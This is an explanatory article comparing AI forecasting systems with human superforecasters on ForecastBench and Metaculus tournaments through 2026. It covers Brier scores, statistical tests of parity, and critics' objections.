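Within days, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* collected other problems that critics had found. The method for dating articles was unreliable, so the bot could have seen later news. Danny Halawi, who had built his own forecasting system, reported that the result did not hold up on other questions. The bot also beat the crowd only after its makers had adjusted its raw probabilities, and FutureSearch asked whether it would still win if the crowd's forecasts were adjusted the same way. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, and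 it disclosed that if a bot this simple worked, much of the company's own work would be obsolete.

Halawi also co-wrote ForecastBench. The benchmark did not test FiveThirtyNine, but it avoided leaked answers by asking about events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. It also tested a roughly similar system, GPT-4o given recent news and prompted to weigh both sides. In the ICLR version, this system scored 0.133, well behind the superforecasters' 0.096, even though its prompt included the crowd forecast. FiveThirtyNine might have done better with its own search and prompts, so the result is evidence against the claim but does not settle it.

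In their announcement of the results, Karger, Bastani and colleagues wrote that AI systems were still worse than superforecasters and, "to a lesser extent", the general public. The evidence that AI was worse than the public was thin, because the public and Claude had nearly tied. The researchers also wrote that "ordinary humans" were outperforming AI, but the public's score came from a pooled forecast rather than a typical person's.

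### Silver against Cowen

Phan and colleagues opened their announcement by quoting Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who expected AI to need another "15 or 20" years to become as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters. Silver was answering a question from the economist Tyler Cowen in *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)* (2024), an episode of Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. They recorded it on 22 July 2024, the day after ForecastBench's forecasts were due. Cowen's own guess was three to four years, "maybe even two". Silver thought that life experience helps with prediction and that loosely structured problems would stay hard for AI.

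Sources differ on Silver's figure because Cowen misremembered it a year later. In *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025), Cowen recalled Silver's answer as "at least 10 to 15 years", and Silver said this was "probably about right". Cowen now expected it to take one to two years, or between July 2026 and July 2027. He thought superforecasters had good methods and discipline but were "not that impressive". Both men were talking about a single superforecaster, an easier target than the group median on ForecastBench.

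### From a clear gap to parity

In their 2024 paper, Karger and colleagues made the first projections of how capable a model would have to be to match the superforecasters, but gave no date. They plotted models' Brier scores against two measures of general capability and extended each trend to the superforecasters' score. One measure was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. On that trend, a model would match the superforecasters at a rating of about 1406. The other measure was the computation used to train the model, and that trend reached the superforecasters' score at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The interval around that figure was too wide for it to be much use as a forecast.

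By October 2025 the newer models were answering different questions from those the superforecasters had answered. Bastani and colleagues therefore used a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which penalises an error less on a hard question than on an easy one. For market questions, they estimated difficulty from the market price's error; for dataset questions, they used a statistical model of all the forecasters' results. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through the models tested in between.

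On this measure the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model, scored 0.101. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani and colleagues concluded that Cowen was closer to being right than Silver.

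Separate projections gave earlier dates, June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. The overall date was probably later because o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, so no single model led on both.

In March 2026 the Institute began reporting scores as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The superforecasters still led in April, by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

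In early July the blogger Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Forecasting Research Institute responded on 16 July with its own results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters' median was still at the top of the table, but several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from it. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

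These systems competed on the tournament leaderboard, which allows search tools, extra training and combinations of models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, as did one anonymous entry. No AI system had done so before. The Institute considers this significant because market questions often call for judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions favour systems that can look up a lot of data.

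A preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, had 17 entries above the superforecasters, but its early rankings can change quickly. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, and three of them had dropped below by April.

The Institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and that the statistical link to them becomes less reliable over time. It added that the rankings could change as more questions resolve. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with AI and superforecasters performing equally well than with an AI lead.

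### Does "statistically indistinguishable" mean equal?

Cassi's high p-value of 0.41 does not show that it and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because the true gap could still be sizeable. The p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.23 standard errors. Suppose the standard error, which measures how much luck affects the gap, was 0.010 Brier points. The superforecasters would then have led by about 0.002, but the 95 per cent interval would run from a lead of 0.022 for the superforecasters to a lead of 0.017 for Cassi. A gap of 0.022 would be larger than GPT-4.5's deficit in October 2025.

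Even a proper test of equality can mislead if it allows too large a margin. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) treated forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other, which FutureSearch criticised. The human crowd in that study scored 0.19, so someone who answered 50 per cent to every question, and scored 0.25, would have counted as equivalent to the crowd.

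### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after the Institute's post. Its main complaint was that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. AI developers have had two years to study the types of dataset question, which were new to the superforecasters. Superforecasters may have improved too, especially as many top forecasters now use AI for research, but the leaderboard can't show this.

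Good Judgment also thinks the questions are unrepresentative. The Institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database or a temperature series can settle these, so Good Judgment calls them "dataset questions in market clothing". Its clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and many want probabilities for several outcomes instead of a yes or no. This is a good reason not to assume that either parity or the superforecasters' 2024 win, which was on the same kinds of questions, extends to such work.

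The superforecasters began alone, but in the group stage they could discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. The company's claim that they worked "largely alone, with minimal updating" is therefore only partly right.

The superforecasters did not work in organised teams, and each question had only eight forecasters on average. Good Judgment says even its basic projects use at least 16, assign people to challenge the reasoning, and update forecasts regularly as news arrives. A full team might well have scored better. The lack of later updates matters less for the comparison, because the AI systems also submit only one forecast per market question.

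Good Judgment's last concern was that the new leaders might be copying market prices, as GPT-4.5 had largely done with the prices in its prompts. The Institute did not address this in its July post. Good Judgment pointed to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and cited market trackers in its explanations. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, they put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so the test covers few events.

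### Did any entry beat the market price?

ForecastBench's adjusted score for a market question is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market price's. A negative score therefore means that the forecaster beat the market. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used this to compare 527 entries with the market as of 11 August. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to showing a real advantage:

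| Forecast | Brier score minus the market's | 95% interval | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median) | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | | 70.9 |

With 527 entries, a few will beat the market by luck. After correcting for this, Dominus found that none did significantly better than the market and 442 did significantly worse. Without the correction, the p-values were 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute had highlighted its high market score, probably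 on many of the same questions.

The test compared the 442 with the price on the due date, though Dominus describes them as worse than the price in their prompts. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price in their prompts. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than a copy of the price in the prompt.

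Cassi cannot have reached 76.6 just by copying the market price, since even a copy of the newer price would have scored 72.3. It may still have started from the price and adjusted it. Some superforecasters did that, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

The superforecasters also look better in this analysis. In the ICLR version, they only matched the crowd forecast on market questions, some of which were still open. On the 57 that have since resolved, they beat the due-date price, with a score of 0.083 against 0.100 (lower is better). These questions now account for half of their overall score.

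The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index depends on the difficulty of all the market questions in the pool, and the newer ones were harder, so index scores from different dates are not comparable.

### Tournaments with fresh human forecasts

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero would be a tie:

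| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The result also depended on which bots were on the team, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

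In July 2026 Good Judgment cited these tournaments as evidence that professionals were winning "by a large margin". That was fair up to mid-2025 but not for spring 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 per cent interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for spring, which rules out a gap close to the previous year's. The interval is therefore stronger evidence of near-equality than a high p-value alone.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete against anyone who enters. One from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with them. He works with Preseen, but he warns that the Cup results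 are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

Superforecasters can still beat a prediction market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they scored 0.086 on 16 US Senate races and Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, but superforecasters would also lead if the Republican won. Senate races tend to swing together, so 16 is a small sample, and the comparison did not include any AI system.

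In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He was less sure about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on those, and experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

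The Institute promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026 but had not published results by 5 December. Good Judgment would prefer a continuous contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts, because it thinks another one-off round would soon go out of date too. The human scores on the leaderboard still come from July 2024.
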